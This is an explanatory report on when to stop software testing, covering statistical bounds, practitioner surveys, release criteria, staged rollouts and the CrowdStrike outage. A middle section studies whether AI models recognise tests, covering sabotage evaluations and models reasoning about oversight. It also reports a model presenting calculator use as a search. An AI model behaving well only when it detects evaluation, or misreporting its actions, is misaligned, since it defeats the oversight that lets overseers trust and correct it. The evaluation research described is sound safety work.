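The zero-failure bound uses only the fact that each test passed. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) also uses what the program did during each test, with methods borrowed from ecology. Ecologists who survey insects in a rainforest never catch every species, but they can estimate how many they have missed from the species they have caught only once. If there are many of these, the survey has probably missed many others. In *STADS*, each test input is treated as an insect, and its species is what the program did with that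 input, such as the path the program took through its code.

The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next test will show a new behaviour is f1/n, where f1 is the number of behaviours seen exactly once and n is the number of tests. If a fuzzer has run 100,000 inputs and 20 behaviours have each appeared once, the estimate is 20 in 100,000, or 1 in 5,000. After a clean run, any failure would be a new behaviour, so Böhme treats this figure as an upper limit on the chance that the next test will expose a failure.

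For the same clean run, the rule of three gives a tighter limit of 0.3 in 10,000. Good-Turing is more useful for deciding whether to continue, because it shows whether the tests are still uncovering anything new. Böhme also gives formulas for predicting how quickly discoveries will become less frequent. If ten other behaviours have appeared exactly twice, the estimated number still undiscovered is 20²/(2 × 10) = 20. Another 100,000 tests would reduce the chance of a new discovery to about 0.7 in 10,000.

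Such predictions become unreliable when a team extends them too far. In this example, the formula predicts a discovery rate of 1 in 100 million after roughly another million tests. The rule of three would require 300 million clean tests to support a failure rate that low. The formula's prediction depends on the estimate of 20 undiscovered behaviours, and it could be badly wrong if there are many more very rare ones.

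The method assumes that the rare behaviours already seen are a guide to those still unseen, and that each test is drawn independently from the same source of inputs. The limit covers only failures that the checker can recognize, on inputs that the fuzzer generates, and those inputs may be very different from what users supply.

Many fuzzers deliberately break the independence assumption. AFL, the one Böhme studied, keeps any input that reaches new code and generates variations on it. Variations on one lucky input can reach a part of the program that earlier tests had almost no chance of reaching. The chance of a discovery then jumps, but the estimate can be too low because it still averages over all the earlier tests. Böhme ran AFL on six security-critical programs for a combined 8.2 months and found the estimates reasonably accurate, with a bias that shrank as the tests accumulated. Böhme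 calls this evaluation preliminary.

### Stopping at the first clean stretch

The zero-failure bound also assumes that the team chose the number of tests in advance. A team may instead test until something fails, repair it, restart the count, and release the product after the first clean run of the required length. This can make the product look more reliable than it is.

Suppose the program fails once in 10,000 payslips and none of the repairs helps. Each attempt at 30,000 clean tests has a 5% chance of success, and the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 40%. A team that keeps trying will eventually succeed, after an average of 19 failed attempts. If it reports only the last 30,000 tests, it will falsely claim, with 95% confidence, that failures are rarer than 1 in 10,000.

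When a team repairs a program and restarts the count, it doesn't know that the repair worked, and the earlier failures are a reason to doubt it. Restarting can seem fair because the repaired program is a new version, and the old failures may no longer apply to it.

A sequential test lets a team check results as they arrive while still controlling the error rate. The simplest correction is to divide the allowed 5% error rate among the planned attempts. With ten attempts at 0.5% each, the team would need about 53,000 clean tests in a single attempt, instead of 30,000.

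In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald developed a method that usually needs fewer tests, called the sequential probability ratio test. The team chooses an acceptable failure rate, say 1 in 100,000, and an unacceptable one, say 1 in 10,000. After each test, it divides the probability of the results so far at the unacceptable rate by their probability at the acceptable rate. Each clean test lowers this ratio slightly, and each failure multiplies it by ten.

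If the team tolerates a 5% chance of each kind of mistake, it accepts the product when the ratio falls to 1/19 and rejects it when the ratio reaches 19. With no failures, the team accepts the product after about 32,700 tests. One failure adds about 25,600 more, and the team rejects the product if two tests fail in the first 18,400. The team never restarts the count for the same version, so every failure counts toward the decision.

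### Forecasting rare behaviour in AI models

A representative test is harder to define for an AI model. Zhao describes an evaluation in which OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. If nine-tenths of a user's questions were of the first kind and the rest were of the second, the model would answer about 87% correctly. With the opposite mix, it would answer about 59% correctly. Another study that Zhao cites found that changing a prompt's format without changing its meaning could shift a model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points.

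Zhao proposes making narrower claims, each for a stated group of users, a task and a version of the model. In one example, testing must show with 95% confidence that fewer than 2.5% of a customer-support model's conversations about billing disputes end in a serious failure. If the conversations were independent and representative, 119 with no serious failures would be enough by the zero-failure bound. With one failure, 188 would be enough.

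Testing for rare harms requires far larger samples. Kim, Gu and colleagues calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) that measuring a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 to within about a tenth of its value takes around 10 million samples. Much recent research therefore tries to learn about rare behaviour from fewer tests.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model shows the unwanted behaviour in response to that query, instead of recording only a pass or fail. A query that produces a safe answer in one test might still produce a harmful one once in 10,000 tries. The highest probability in a set of queries tends to rise as the set grows, and they found that this rise often follows a regular pattern. They took the ten highest probabilities in a small test set, converted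 each probability p to a score of -ln(-ln p), fitted a straight line relating the scores to the logarithm of the number of queries, and extended the line to larger sets.

In one experiment, researchers used 100 to 1,000 queries that sought instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. From these, they forecast how likely the most effective of 10,000 to 90,000 similar queries would be to elicit such instructions. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast 90,000. Some misses were very large, and the average error across all settings, calculated on a logarithmic scale, was a factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for a simpler method. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

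Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is easier to calculate than the probability of any harmful answer. The test queries and the later queries also came from the same source. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when users change their behaviour after release, or when attackers adapt to the model.

A different approach is to test more heavily where failures are likely and then correct for the oversampling. If a tester tries a certain kind of input 50 times as often as it occurs in the reference set, each failure on it counts as one-fiftieth of a failure. Kim and colleagues used this method on mathematics problems with interchangeable names and numbers. Failures clustered heavily. In one problem, 82% of a model's failures involved the fraction 2/7. Concentrating on such cases reduced the number of samples they needed by a factor of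 up to 156. Among models that were all more than 99.9% accurate, failure rates differed by a factor of up to 2.4. The method relied on a complete list of possible inputs with known probabilities, which nobody has for ordinary conversation.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, 313 harmful questions. When they asked each question once, the model gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each question, 74% of the questions produced at least one harmful answer. To need fewer samples, they altered the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then reweighted the results to match the original model. This let them estimate probabilities near 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. But rewording a question could change the probability of a harmful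 answer by several orders of magnitude, so a low estimate for one wording is weak evidence about other wordings.

An efficient estimate can also describe the wrong population. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that can estimate the probability of extremely long answers with as few as 200 evaluations and no access to a model's internals. But the prompts are artificial strings drawn from a mathematical distribution, and the paper presents its results as a way to compare models, not as estimates of how often such answers occur in use.

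OpenAI has tried to solve this problem by replaying real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took recent ChatGPT conversations, removed the last reply and had an unreleased model write a new one. They counted unwanted behaviours in the new replies to forecast how common these would be after release, then compared the forecasts with what happened. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations and 20 categories of behaviour. The forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

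The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was far greater, and involved the model sometimes using its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. They attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the live service. Overall, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming the previous model's rates would stay the same, though they were better in most of the categories where the rate changed substantially. The researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the results, but their method included an update made after the model's release.

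OpenAI doesn't expect this method to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. At a billion messages a day, a behaviour slightly rarer than that would occur about 5,000 times daily. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would have about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million conversations.

### Can models tell tests from real use?

All these methods assume that a model behaves in tests as it would in use. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) examines that assumption. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, tested whether models working as research assistants inside an AI company would sabotage safety research. The tests used a simulated workplace in which another model played the user and made up the results of commands.

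The researchers checked the simulation's realism by running tasks in it from records of their own staff's work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They asked three Claude models which of two records came from a test. Two of the models did worse than chance, and the third, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time.

The models recognized the sabotage tests much more easily, often because the situations were unusually sensitive and high-stakes. Some mentioned without prompting that the situation might be a test. When the models could reason before answering, the early Opus 4.5 mentioned this possibility in 17.1% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 36.3%.

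Souly and colleagues found no sabotage by these models or by OpenAI's GPT-5, but they warn that a model might sabotage research only when confident it won't be caught. They partly defend their tests by arguing that if a real opportunity for sabotage would look just as suspicious to the model, its suspicion during the test is realistic. That argument works only if such opportunities arise in real use and look much like the ones in the test.

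Standard tests are even easier to recognize. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work, and it labelled 98.9% to 100% of those from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of those from real conversations. The clues were often obvious, such as an exam-style question. A model that recognizes a test when asked may not act on that knowledge, but GPT-5.2 also reasoned about the oversight process in 62% to 76% of the records from alignment tests, which look for deception and other misbehaviour, compared with 0.12% of those from real conversations.

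Suppose, as a worst case, that a model behaves well whenever it recognizes a test, and that it recognizes 98.9% of them. Only about 330 of 30,000 clean tests would then provide evidence about its behaviour in use. The 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate would rise from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 110. If the model recognized every test, the clean run would set no limit on that rate.

Replaying real conversations removes most of the clues that a model is being tested. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 judged 5.1% of the simulated conversations to be tests, about the same rate as for real ones. Separately, Williams and colleagues extended the method to coding agents, which can run hundreds of commands in a task. A model simulated the results of those commands, with access to the original code and records of past commands. When a second model was asked to pick the real record from a pair,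 it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, up from 11.6% when the simulator lacked that access. But ordinary conversations and coding tasks rarely offer an opportunity for serious sabotage, so developers still need tests designed for it, and models recognize those tests most easily.

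## What stopping rules do software teams use in practice?

Few software teams calculate a best stopping date or a confidence limit before they release a product. In surveys about why they stop testing, teams mostly mention a completed set of tests, the customer's approval or a deadline.

### What practitioners say

In 2013, 202 software engineers responded to *A Survey of Software Engineering Practices in Turkey*, though not all answered every question. The survey asked them to rate six reasons for ending testing on a five-point scale. The most widely used reason by far was that all the test cases had run without finding more defects. A fixed deadline averaged 2.6 and a fixed budget 2.1. Targets for code coverage, such as running 90% of the program's statements, were unpopular.

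Surveys elsewhere let respondents pick several reasons. Garousi and Varma repeated a 2004 survey five years later in *A Replicated Survey of Software Testing Practices in the Canadian Province of Alberta*. Väyrynen's Finnish thesis on testing practices, *Ohjelmistotestauksen käytännöt ja ongelmat* (2014), reports the results of a later Canada-wide survey. The largest survey was ISTQB's, with respondents in 89 countries. *A preliminary survey on software testing practices in Khyber PakhtunKhwa region* (Latif and Rana, 2020) gives its main figures.

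| Survey | Respondents | Most common answer | Fixed time or deadline | No formal rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alberta, 2009 | 53 | Acceptance tests passed (70%) | 22% | 29% |
| Canada, published 2013 | 246 | No formal rule (40%) | 37% | 40% |
| Turkey, 2013 | 202 | All tests run without new defects | 2.6 out of 5 | – |
| Worldwide, 2015–16 | Over 3,200 | Test coverage (73%) | 46% | – |

The worldwide and Turkish figures for coverage seem to conflict, probably because the two surveys measured different things. ISTQB's own summary refers to requirements coverage, the share of the product's requirements that the tests have checked. A team can test every requirement without knowing how much of the code its tests have run. ISTQB also involved its training providers in the survey, so its respondents may work more formally than most.

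In the Alberta survey, 29% of respondents is about 15 people out of roughly 50, and even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of 12 percentage points. *Industrial Surveys on Software Testing Practices* (Bäckström, 2022) notes that most such surveys cover a single country or region, so their results are hard to generalize.

Deadlines probably matter more than these answers suggest. A manager with three weeks for testing may approve a three-week plan, and the team can then truthfully report that it stopped because it finished the plan. But deadlines also slip. According to Väyrynen, an Australian survey of 65 organizations found that only 22% kept testing within budget, while about 42% spent one and a half times the planned time and money.

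In an undated online poll by the research firm Gartner, 503 participants chose their top three reasons for stopping testing. Twenty percent chose a project deadline, and 30% chose the share of critical business processes that had passed their tests. In a comment, an IT manager in construction welcomed the low figure for deadlines but suspected that "the reality is different".

In *Automatic High-Level Test Case Generation using Large Language Models* (2025), 25 of 26 practitioners said deciding what to test was the hardest part of testing, and the other chose writing the test scripts. If teams are unsure what belongs in a test plan, finishing it is weak evidence that they have tested enough.

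Individual developers also decide when to stop testing their own code, before anyone discusses a release. *How Developers Engineer Test Cases* (2021) reports that some of the developers researchers observed checked a coverage report, and many reread the code and tests near the end, mostly by skimming. Experience also influenced when they felt they had done enough.

For *A Survey on Code Coverage as a Stopping Criterion for Unit Testing*, Smith and Williams (2008) recruited 605 people, starting from Williams's own address book. Among the 223 developers, testers and managers who answered the question, 29.5% used coverage to decide when to stop writing automated tests for individual components. Another 25.5% used coverage, but not for that purpose. Smith and Williams asked others what they relied on instead. Of the 187 who answered, 48% stopped once they had tested the most important parts of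 the code, and 23.5% stopped when time ran out.

### The release meeting

In a more formal process, the people responsible for a product meet to compare its condition with exit criteria they agreed on earlier. Felderer and Schieferdecker list typical criteria: every test has run successfully, someone has retested and signed off every issue, or the product meets all its acceptance criteria. Some teams also set a limit on residual risk, and may report that risk on a traffic-light chart (red for high, yellow for medium, green for low).

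The payroll team might agree on these criteria:

- The testers have run every planned test, and at least 98% passed.
- No critical or high-severity defect is open, and no more than ten medium ones are.
- The tests run at least 80% of the program's statements.
- The heads of development, testing and customer support have signed off.

Suppose the team meets all its release criteria except one, because a high-severity defect prints the wrong year on some tax forms. The people at the release meeting can postpone the release, remove the tax forms from it, or grant a waiver, which allows the release despite the failed criterion. A good waiver records the reason, who accepted the risk, and when the repair is due. They might grant one here if nobody will print a tax form for another four months.

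Testers usually take part in the release decision without controlling it. Of the ten release practices covered in the Turkish survey, the most common was including testing or quality assurance representatives in the decision, and the least common was letting quality assurance decide alone. In an earlier survey by Kirk and Tempero, which the Turkish researchers cite, 73% of respondents said that quality assurance never decided alone.

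Small teams can use a less formal process. *Automated and manual testing as part of the research software development process* (2022) describes how the developers of RCE, a piece of research software, prepare a release. A test manager checks that every new feature has test cases, assigns testers to different computer platforms, and holds two half-hour meetings a week until testing ends. The team can waive a failed test by marking it "Failed & Postponed", which means that it will fix the problem in a later release.

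Much the same procedure now appears in software development by AI agents. In *AppLooper* (2026), agents build and test an application, and automated checks determine when they should pause for its owner to inspect it. The system grades issues from low to blocking. If a highest-priority defect prevents a core task, the agents must repair it and repeat the tests, and the owner's inspection starts again. The owner decides whether to release the application. A release record collects the evidence, and results from simulated users are labeled so that nobody mistakes them for reports from real people.

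### How a risky product can pass

A product can meet all four of the payroll team's criteria and still be dangerous to release, because none of them measures residual risk.

Code coverage records which code the tests ran, but not whether they checked the results. Suppose a test calculates the pay of someone who worked 45 hours but never compares the answer with the correct amount. It covers the overtime calculation completely, yet would still pass if the program paid nothing for the extra five hours. Coverage also can't reveal missing code. If the programmer forgot that overtime on public holidays pays double, the tests could still reach 100% coverage, because coverage counts only code that exists.

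Low coverage is more informative than high coverage. If no test has run a piece of code, the team has no test evidence that it works, a point that Smith and Williams trace back to 1963. They also review two studies of whether tests with high coverage find more faults. One examined versions of a flight program written by 34 teams and concluded that coverage indicates how varied the tests are but has no direct relation to the share of faults they find. The other, of 12 versions of a program, suggested that coverage and fault detection may rise together only because both increase with the number of tests. A team that adds careless tests to reach 80% coverage could therefore find few additional faults.

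A count of open defects includes only those that somebody has found and reported, so a team can reach zero without testing thoroughly. The count also depends on how people assign severity. An error of 50 cents per payslip looks minor, but it costs 100,000 workers a total of $50,000 every month. When the release criteria forbid high-severity defects, a team under pressure has a reason to rate them as medium.

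A high pass rate is no evidence about cases that nobody planned to test, such as the February payslips.

Multiple sign-offs add less protection than they appear to if everyone relies on the same test report. The risk from waivers can also add up. If a team grants ten, each with an independent 2% chance of a serious failure, the chance of at least one is 18%. A team that reviews each waiver separately may never discuss the combined risk.

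### Error budgets

Teams that run online services can use the service's actual failures to decide whether the next release should go ahead. In site reliability engineering, an approach that began at Google, they do this with an error budget, which is the amount of failure the team will tolerate over a set period. The team sets the budget by choosing a reliability target. If the target is 99.9% availability, the service may be unavailable for 0.1% of the time, or about 43 minutes in a 30-day month.

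Suppose the payroll company runs its program as a website. A faulty release on the 5th takes the site down for 20 minutes, which leaves 23 minutes in the month's budget. Another on the 17th causes a 25-minute outage and puts the total nearly two minutes over budget. Under a typical policy, the team then stops releasing new features and works on reliability until the budget recovers, though it can still release urgent repairs. With a target of 99.99%, the monthly budget would be only 4.3 minutes, and the first outage alone would have exceeded it more than four times over.

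Teams can also count failed requests instead of minutes of downtime. With a 99.9% target, a service that receives 10 million requests a month can fail on 10,000 of them. This works better for services that are rarely down completely but often fail for some users.

An error budget gives a team a reason to test enough, though it doesn't specify how long to test a release. If careless releases use up the budget, the developers can't release for a while. If a team finishes every month with 40 minutes of its budget left, it may be testing more than its target requires and could release faster. The team also agrees on the policy in advance, so it doesn't have to argue under pressure about whether to release.

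An error budget covers only the failures that the team has chosen to measure. If a payroll website stays up all month but underpays thousands of workers, it uses none of its budget unless the team also counts wrong results. A minute of downtime uses the same share of the budget on payday as on a quiet Sunday night. The method also needs a record of real use, so teams can't use it to justify a first release, and a month of good service is little evidence about the risk of a rare disaster. It suits products whose failures are frequent enough to count, minor enough to tolerate and quick to reverse.

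### When to close a paid testing task

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Crowdtesting*, studied how a company decided when to stop testing, a decision it made hundreds of times. In crowdtesting, a company pays people online to try a product and report problems. Managers at one of China's largest crowdtesting platforms told the researchers that deciding when to close a task was largely guesswork. They usually set a limit in advance, such as five days or 400 workers, and made it generous to avoid closing too soon.

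Wang and colleagues collected all 218 tasks that the platform closed in May and June 2017, with 46,434 reports. An average task had 213 reports but only 26 different bugs, since later reports mostly repeated earlier ones. The researchers replayed each task and tested eight methods for closing it sooner. The simplest method closed a task after a set number of consecutive reports without a new bug, usually 18 to 21. Two others used the shape of the discovery curve.

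The remaining five used capture-recapture, which biologists use to estimate animal populations. If earlier reports contain 20 different bugs, the latest batch contains 10, and 8 appear in both, the estimated total is 20 × 10/8 = 25. The workers have found 22 so far, so the task should stay open.

The simplest method did best overall. In the median task, it found 91% of the known bugs and saved 49% of the cost. The simplest form of capture-recapture came close, with 93% and 48%. More elaborate versions, which had done well in studies of software inspection, did worse. One saved only 6.5% of the cost, and another found only half the bugs. The researchers suggest that those versions suit a fixed group of inspectors better than a crowd whose members come and go.

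The results varied widely between tasks. In 19 of the 218 tasks, discoveries stopped for a while and then rose sharply again, which misled all eight methods. The statistics of runs without a new bug would predict this. After 18 such reports in a row, the 95% upper limit on the chance that the next report contains a new bug is still about 15%, and even that limit is too low for a rule that stops testing at the first quiet stretch.

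The true share of bugs found is probably lower than 91%, because "known bugs" includes only those that workers had reported by the time the platform actually closed the task. The researchers also chose the number of quiet reports using the same 218 tasks on which they measured performance, although nearby values gave similar results.

Closing a task early is worthwhile only if the missed bugs cost less than the money saved. A task cost about 3,000 yuan. Closing it early would save roughly 1,470 yuan and miss two or three of the average 26 bugs, a saving of about 630 yuan per missed bug. A single crash that drives away customers could cost far more, but the study did not weight bugs by severity.

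*AdaStop* (2026), a paper on testing neural networks, includes the same kind of rule among four ways to stop. It describes stopping after a run of fault-free results as simple but only loosely connected to costs and benefits. Its default is a version of the cost rule.

### Why are formal models rare?

Practitioners have given only indirect answers about why teams don't use reliability growth models. The Turkish survey mentioned the models only as an example of stopping when no more bugs appear, and neither it nor the Alberta survey covered reasons for not using them. When Garousi and Varma asked what kept companies from adopting testing methods and tools in general, respondents named cost first, then lack of expertise, then time. Smith and Williams asked why people didn't use code coverage, a much simpler measure. A quarter of the practitioners who answered did not find it useful, and 10%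 could not find a good tool for their programming language.

Researchers have offered broader explanations, with less evidence. The Turkish researchers concluded that most practitioners were unaware of the advantages of coverage measures, but many of Smith and Williams's respondents knew about coverage and had decided against using it as a stopping rule. Väyrynen infers from the number of companies without formal criteria that companies often seem to care more about getting the product to customers quickly. Bäckström thinks that much testing research has little connection with the industry. One example is mutation testing, which plants small faults in a program to see whether the tests detect them. It would expose the payroll test that never checks its answer. Researchers have studied it for about 50 years, yet Bäckström found no mention of it in ISTQB's syllabuses.

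Missing data may be a more basic obstacle. The Turkish respondents seldom measured how many defects they found per day or how many tests they ran in a given period, and reliability growth models need such data. Few teams can estimate the cost of a late failure well either.

The crowdtesting results suggest that teams may lose little by using a simple stopping rule for short, cheap tasks. A formal model is easier to justify when one missed fault could cost more than the whole test, but the model's estimate of the cost of failure is also hardest to check in those cases.

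## When can testing continue after release?

Under all the stopping rules described so far, testing ends on the day of release, but an organization can choose the release date and the end of testing separately. The payroll company could release its program in March, continue testing until June, and repair whatever faults its testers and customers find during that time. The best release date then depends partly on how much it costs the company to find and repair faults after release.

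Users find faults that testers miss, because there are more users than testers and their computers differ. *The Influence of Software Process Maturity and Customer Error Reporting* (August and Niculescu, 2013) notes that testers often can't reproduce a customer's error even with the same input, because the cause lies in the customer's operating system, files or other programs. Automatic error reports help because they often record these conditions. By 2010, Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, was receiving 2.5 million crash reports a day. Microsoft's chief executive wrote in 2002 that error reports had helped the company eliminate more than half of all Office XP errors with a single update.

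### What patches do to the release date

A patch is a repair that a developer sends to copies of a product already in use. Writing one costs about the same however many customers there are. A patch that takes $10,000 of programmers' time costs $10 per customer if there are 1,000 customers, and one cent per customer if there are 1 million. By contrast, a carmaker with a faulty brake has to pay to repair each car it recalls.

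*Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2003) uses an economic model to compare software with physical goods. Because patching software is mostly a fixed cost, a vendor with a large market has an incentive to sell a buggier product early and fix it later. According to the paper's 2006 version, market size has no such effect on the quality of physical goods. At comparable costs, a software monopolist releases a product with more bugs than a monopolist selling physical goods does, but invests more in supporting it after release.

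If cheap patching halved the extra cost of a late fix in the 200-fault program, the best time to stop testing under the cost formula would move from 46 days to 32, and 40 faults would be left instead of 20.

A less expected result of the model is that the monopolist still releases later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society. A likely reason is that customers would benefit from using the product sooner, even with its bugs, but the vendor, which pays for the patches, can't charge them for all of that benefit. This argument for early release is strongest when the people who suffer the failures also get the early use, and weaker when failures harm outsiders.

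Patches also protect only the people who install them. Microsoft released a patch for a serious Windows flaw in March 2017, and two months later the WannaCry attack still hit more than 200,000 computers. A vendor that runs the software on its own machines can repair it for everyone at once. *Patching the Cloud* adds that such a vendor bears more of the cost of defects than one whose customers run the software themselves.

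### When customers become the testers

August and Niculescu start from the Goel-Okumoto curve, in which testers find a fixed share of the remaining faults each day. In their model, the company stops testing at release and its customers take over. From then on, the share of remaining faults found each day is

(number of users) × (share who send reports) × (share of remaining faults that one reporting user finds per day)

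Suppose the testers found 5% of the remaining faults a day, and each user who sends reports finds 0.001% a day. If a quarter of users send them, 20,000 users find faults as quickly as the testers did, and 200,000 find them ten times as quickly.

The company pays for testing before release, and then for processing reports and repairing faults. It also loses customers' goodwill. A customer's report costs more to process than a tester's. The cost of lost goodwill depends on the number of users multiplied by the number of remaining faults, so a fault that remains while the number of users grows costs more than one that early customers report.

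In the model, more error reports are a reason to release earlier when lost goodwill costs much more than processing reports, because they let the company repair faults sooner. But if reports are expensive to process, and customers find faults slowly compared with the company's testers, more reporting can make a later release more profitable, because the company saves money by finding more of the faults itself. In the paper's numerical examples, the best release date moves by no more than about 3% of the product's life as the share of users who report rises from none to all.

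Beta tests, in which outsiders try a product before release, involve a similar choice. A larger group of testers finds faults faster. The model suggests that a company should usually test for longer with a larger group, to get more out of it, if the product has few faults and reports are cheap to process. If reports are expensive to process, the company should release earlier. August and Niculescu give the example of Blizzard, a games company known for quality, which extended a beta test and enlarged the group at the same time.

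An early release gives the company a longer sales period and cheaper testing. Customers get the product sooner, but they also report bugs and suffer failures, including security breaches that may go unnoticed. The company counts this harm only to the extent that it loses customers' goodwill. These results are theoretical, and cases such as Blizzard's were chosen afterward to illustrate them, so neither shows that companies generally behave this way.

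### How a staged release works

In a staged release, a developer gives a new version to a small group of users, compares its performance with the old version's, and then either releases it to more users or returns to the old version. Developers often call the first group a canary and the later groups rings.

Suppose the payroll website has 1 million users. The company gives the new version to 10,000 of them, chosen at random, and watches another 10,000 who still have the old one. It needs the second group because errors also rise for unrelated reasons, such as a busy payday. On the first day, 100 users of the old version see an error. If both groups had the same software, the number of users seeing errors would usually differ by fewer than 30. The company could therefore decide in advance to restore the old version if errors affect at least 30 more users in the new version's group, and otherwise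 to expand the release to 100,000 users.

If the new version is no worse, this rule causes a false alarm about 2% of the time. If the new version raises the share of users who see an error from 1% to 1.5%, the rule detects the problem about 90% of the time. It would miss a rise to 1.1% about 90% of the time, even though another 1,000 people a day would see errors after full release. With 100,000 users in each group and the same rate of false alarms, the company would detect the smaller rise a little over half the time.

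Firefox used stages on a much larger scale. *On Rapid Releases and Software Testing*, by Mäntylä, Adams and colleagues, describes the system Mozilla adopted in 2011, in which each version passed through four channels and spent six weeks in each. Developers added new features to the Nightly channel as soon as they were ready. Every six weeks, the features moved to Aurora, except any that needed more work. Managers then chose which would go to Beta, and the mature ones reached the main channel. A feature therefore took at least 12 to 18 weeks to reach the general public, depending on when in the cycle it entered Nightly.

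If a failure hits 1 user in 50,000 during a six-week stage, and users are affected independently, the chance that it hits nobody in a channel with n users is about e^(-n/50,000). Nightly has about 100,000 users, so that chance is e^(-2), or 14%, and the failure has an 86% chance of appearing at least once.

One crash is rarely enough to act on, since a faulty memory chip might have caused it. The last column of the table assumes that one in ten affected users sends a report and that developers need five matching reports to recognize a problem.

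| Channel | Approximate users | Expected number affected | Chance of at least one case | Chance of at least five reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nightly | 100,000 | 2 | 86% | Under 0.001% |
| Aurora | 1 million | 20 | Over 99.99% | 5% |
| Beta | 10 million | 200 | Over 99.99% | Over 99.99% |
| Main | Over 100 million | Over 2,000 | Over 99.99% | Over 99.99% |

The failure would almost certainly occur by the end of Aurora, but developers would probably not recognize it until Beta. If they stopped it then, it would have affected at most about 220 people instead of more than 2,000. A failure 100 times rarer would have a 2% chance of appearing in Nightly, 18% in Aurora and 86% in Beta.

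These figures are reliable only if early users resemble everyone else. People who volunteer for an unfinished browser may have newer computers, so a fault that occurs only with an old printer could go unnoticed in three channels and appear in the fourth. Microsoft suggests that customers of its Defender security software could put less valuable machines in earlier rings than more valuable ones. That limits the damage from a bad update, but it makes the early results a poorer guide to how the update will affect the more valuable machines.

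### The CrowdStrike outage

In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows devices worldwide, according to The Hacker News (2024). The company released it without a staged rollout. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released the update at 04:09 UTC on July 19 and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27.

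CrowdStrike released new versions of its sensor, the program that watches each computer for attacks, in stages. They went first to the company's own staff, then to early adopters, and then to everyone else, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. But CrowdStrike treated its detection rules, which tell the sensor what suspicious behaviour to look for, as data rather than code. It released them without stages so that customers could respond quickly to new threats.

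CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch that had been dormant since February. A new template for detection rules had 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values. The sensor didn't need the missing value as long as the 21st field contained a wildcard, which matches anything. On July 19, a rule used a specific criterion in that field for the first time. When the sensor tried to read the missing value, it read past the memory set aside for the other 20 and crashed Windows.

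The template and its rules had passed several checks:

- Before the February release, the sensor passed its standard tests. The 12 automated test cases for the template all had a wildcard in the 21st field.
- On March 5, the template passed a stress test on a variety of operating systems and workloads.
- Between March 5 and April 24, CrowdStrike released four rules based on the template, and all of them worked as expected.
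- On July 19, a program that checks rules before release approved the new one, because it wrongly assumed that the sensor would supply 21 values.

CrowdStrike's staff relied on the March test, the checking program and the earlier successes when they released the new rule. However, the inputs used in those earlier successes could not have exposed the fault, and nobody had run the new rule through the part of the sensor that would read it.

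A staged release would almost certainly have revealed the problem. An affected computer crashed as soon as Windows next reported a common type of message between programs, so a few dozen machines would have been enough. Staging a security update does leave customers in later stages without the new protection while they wait. On July 19 that delay would probably have done little harm, since the update was meant to gather data on possible new attack techniques.

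Quickly withdrawing the update protected machines that had not yet received it, but didn't repair those that had crashed. Ten days later, about 99% of the sensors were back online, and the remaining gap was within the normal weekly variation.

CrowdStrike corrected the number of inputs, made the sensor check for missing values, and added tests with a specific criterion in every field. It also began testing every new rule and releasing rules in stages, starting with a canary group. After each stage, staff collect data before deciding whether to continue or go back. The company also gave customers more control over when and where they receive the rules, and hired two outside firms to review the sensor's code.

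According to Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025), security companies in its partner programme must now release updates gradually, use deployment rings and monitor the results. CrowdStrike says it meets the new standards.

### When is it fair to learn from users?

Leaving some testing until after release is easiest to defend when the likely harm is small, someone will notice it quickly, the developer can reverse it, and the people exposed to it have agreed. CrowdStrike's failure was easy to notice, but it was large and hard to reverse, and customers had little control over when they received the rules.

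A quick rollback helps little if the organization is slow to notice the harm. Suppose a fault underpays 500 people a day, and the company takes 30 days to notice it and one day to repair it. The fault would underpay 15,500 people. Repairing it instantly would spare only 500 of them, while noticing it a week sooner would spare 3,500.

Rolling back the software may not reverse the harm either. The payroll company can pay its workers what it owes them, but it can't undo an eviction that followed a missed payday. Learning from users can't prevent a rare disaster, because the first useful report would come only when the disaster happened.

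Firefox's Nightly users chose an unfinished browser, but a worker whose employer uses the payroll website didn't choose to take part in a test and may not know that the company is comparing two versions. A customer's consent also doesn't cover everyone at risk. A hospital can agree to receive updates early, but a faulty update may harm its patients.

### Withdrawing an AI model

A developer can withdraw an AI model that it runs on its own computers, but not weights it has already published. Publishing weights also makes a staged release difficult, because anyone in the first group can pass them on. A cautious developer would therefore first release the model in stages as a hosted service, and publish the weights only if it could accept the remaining faults permanently.

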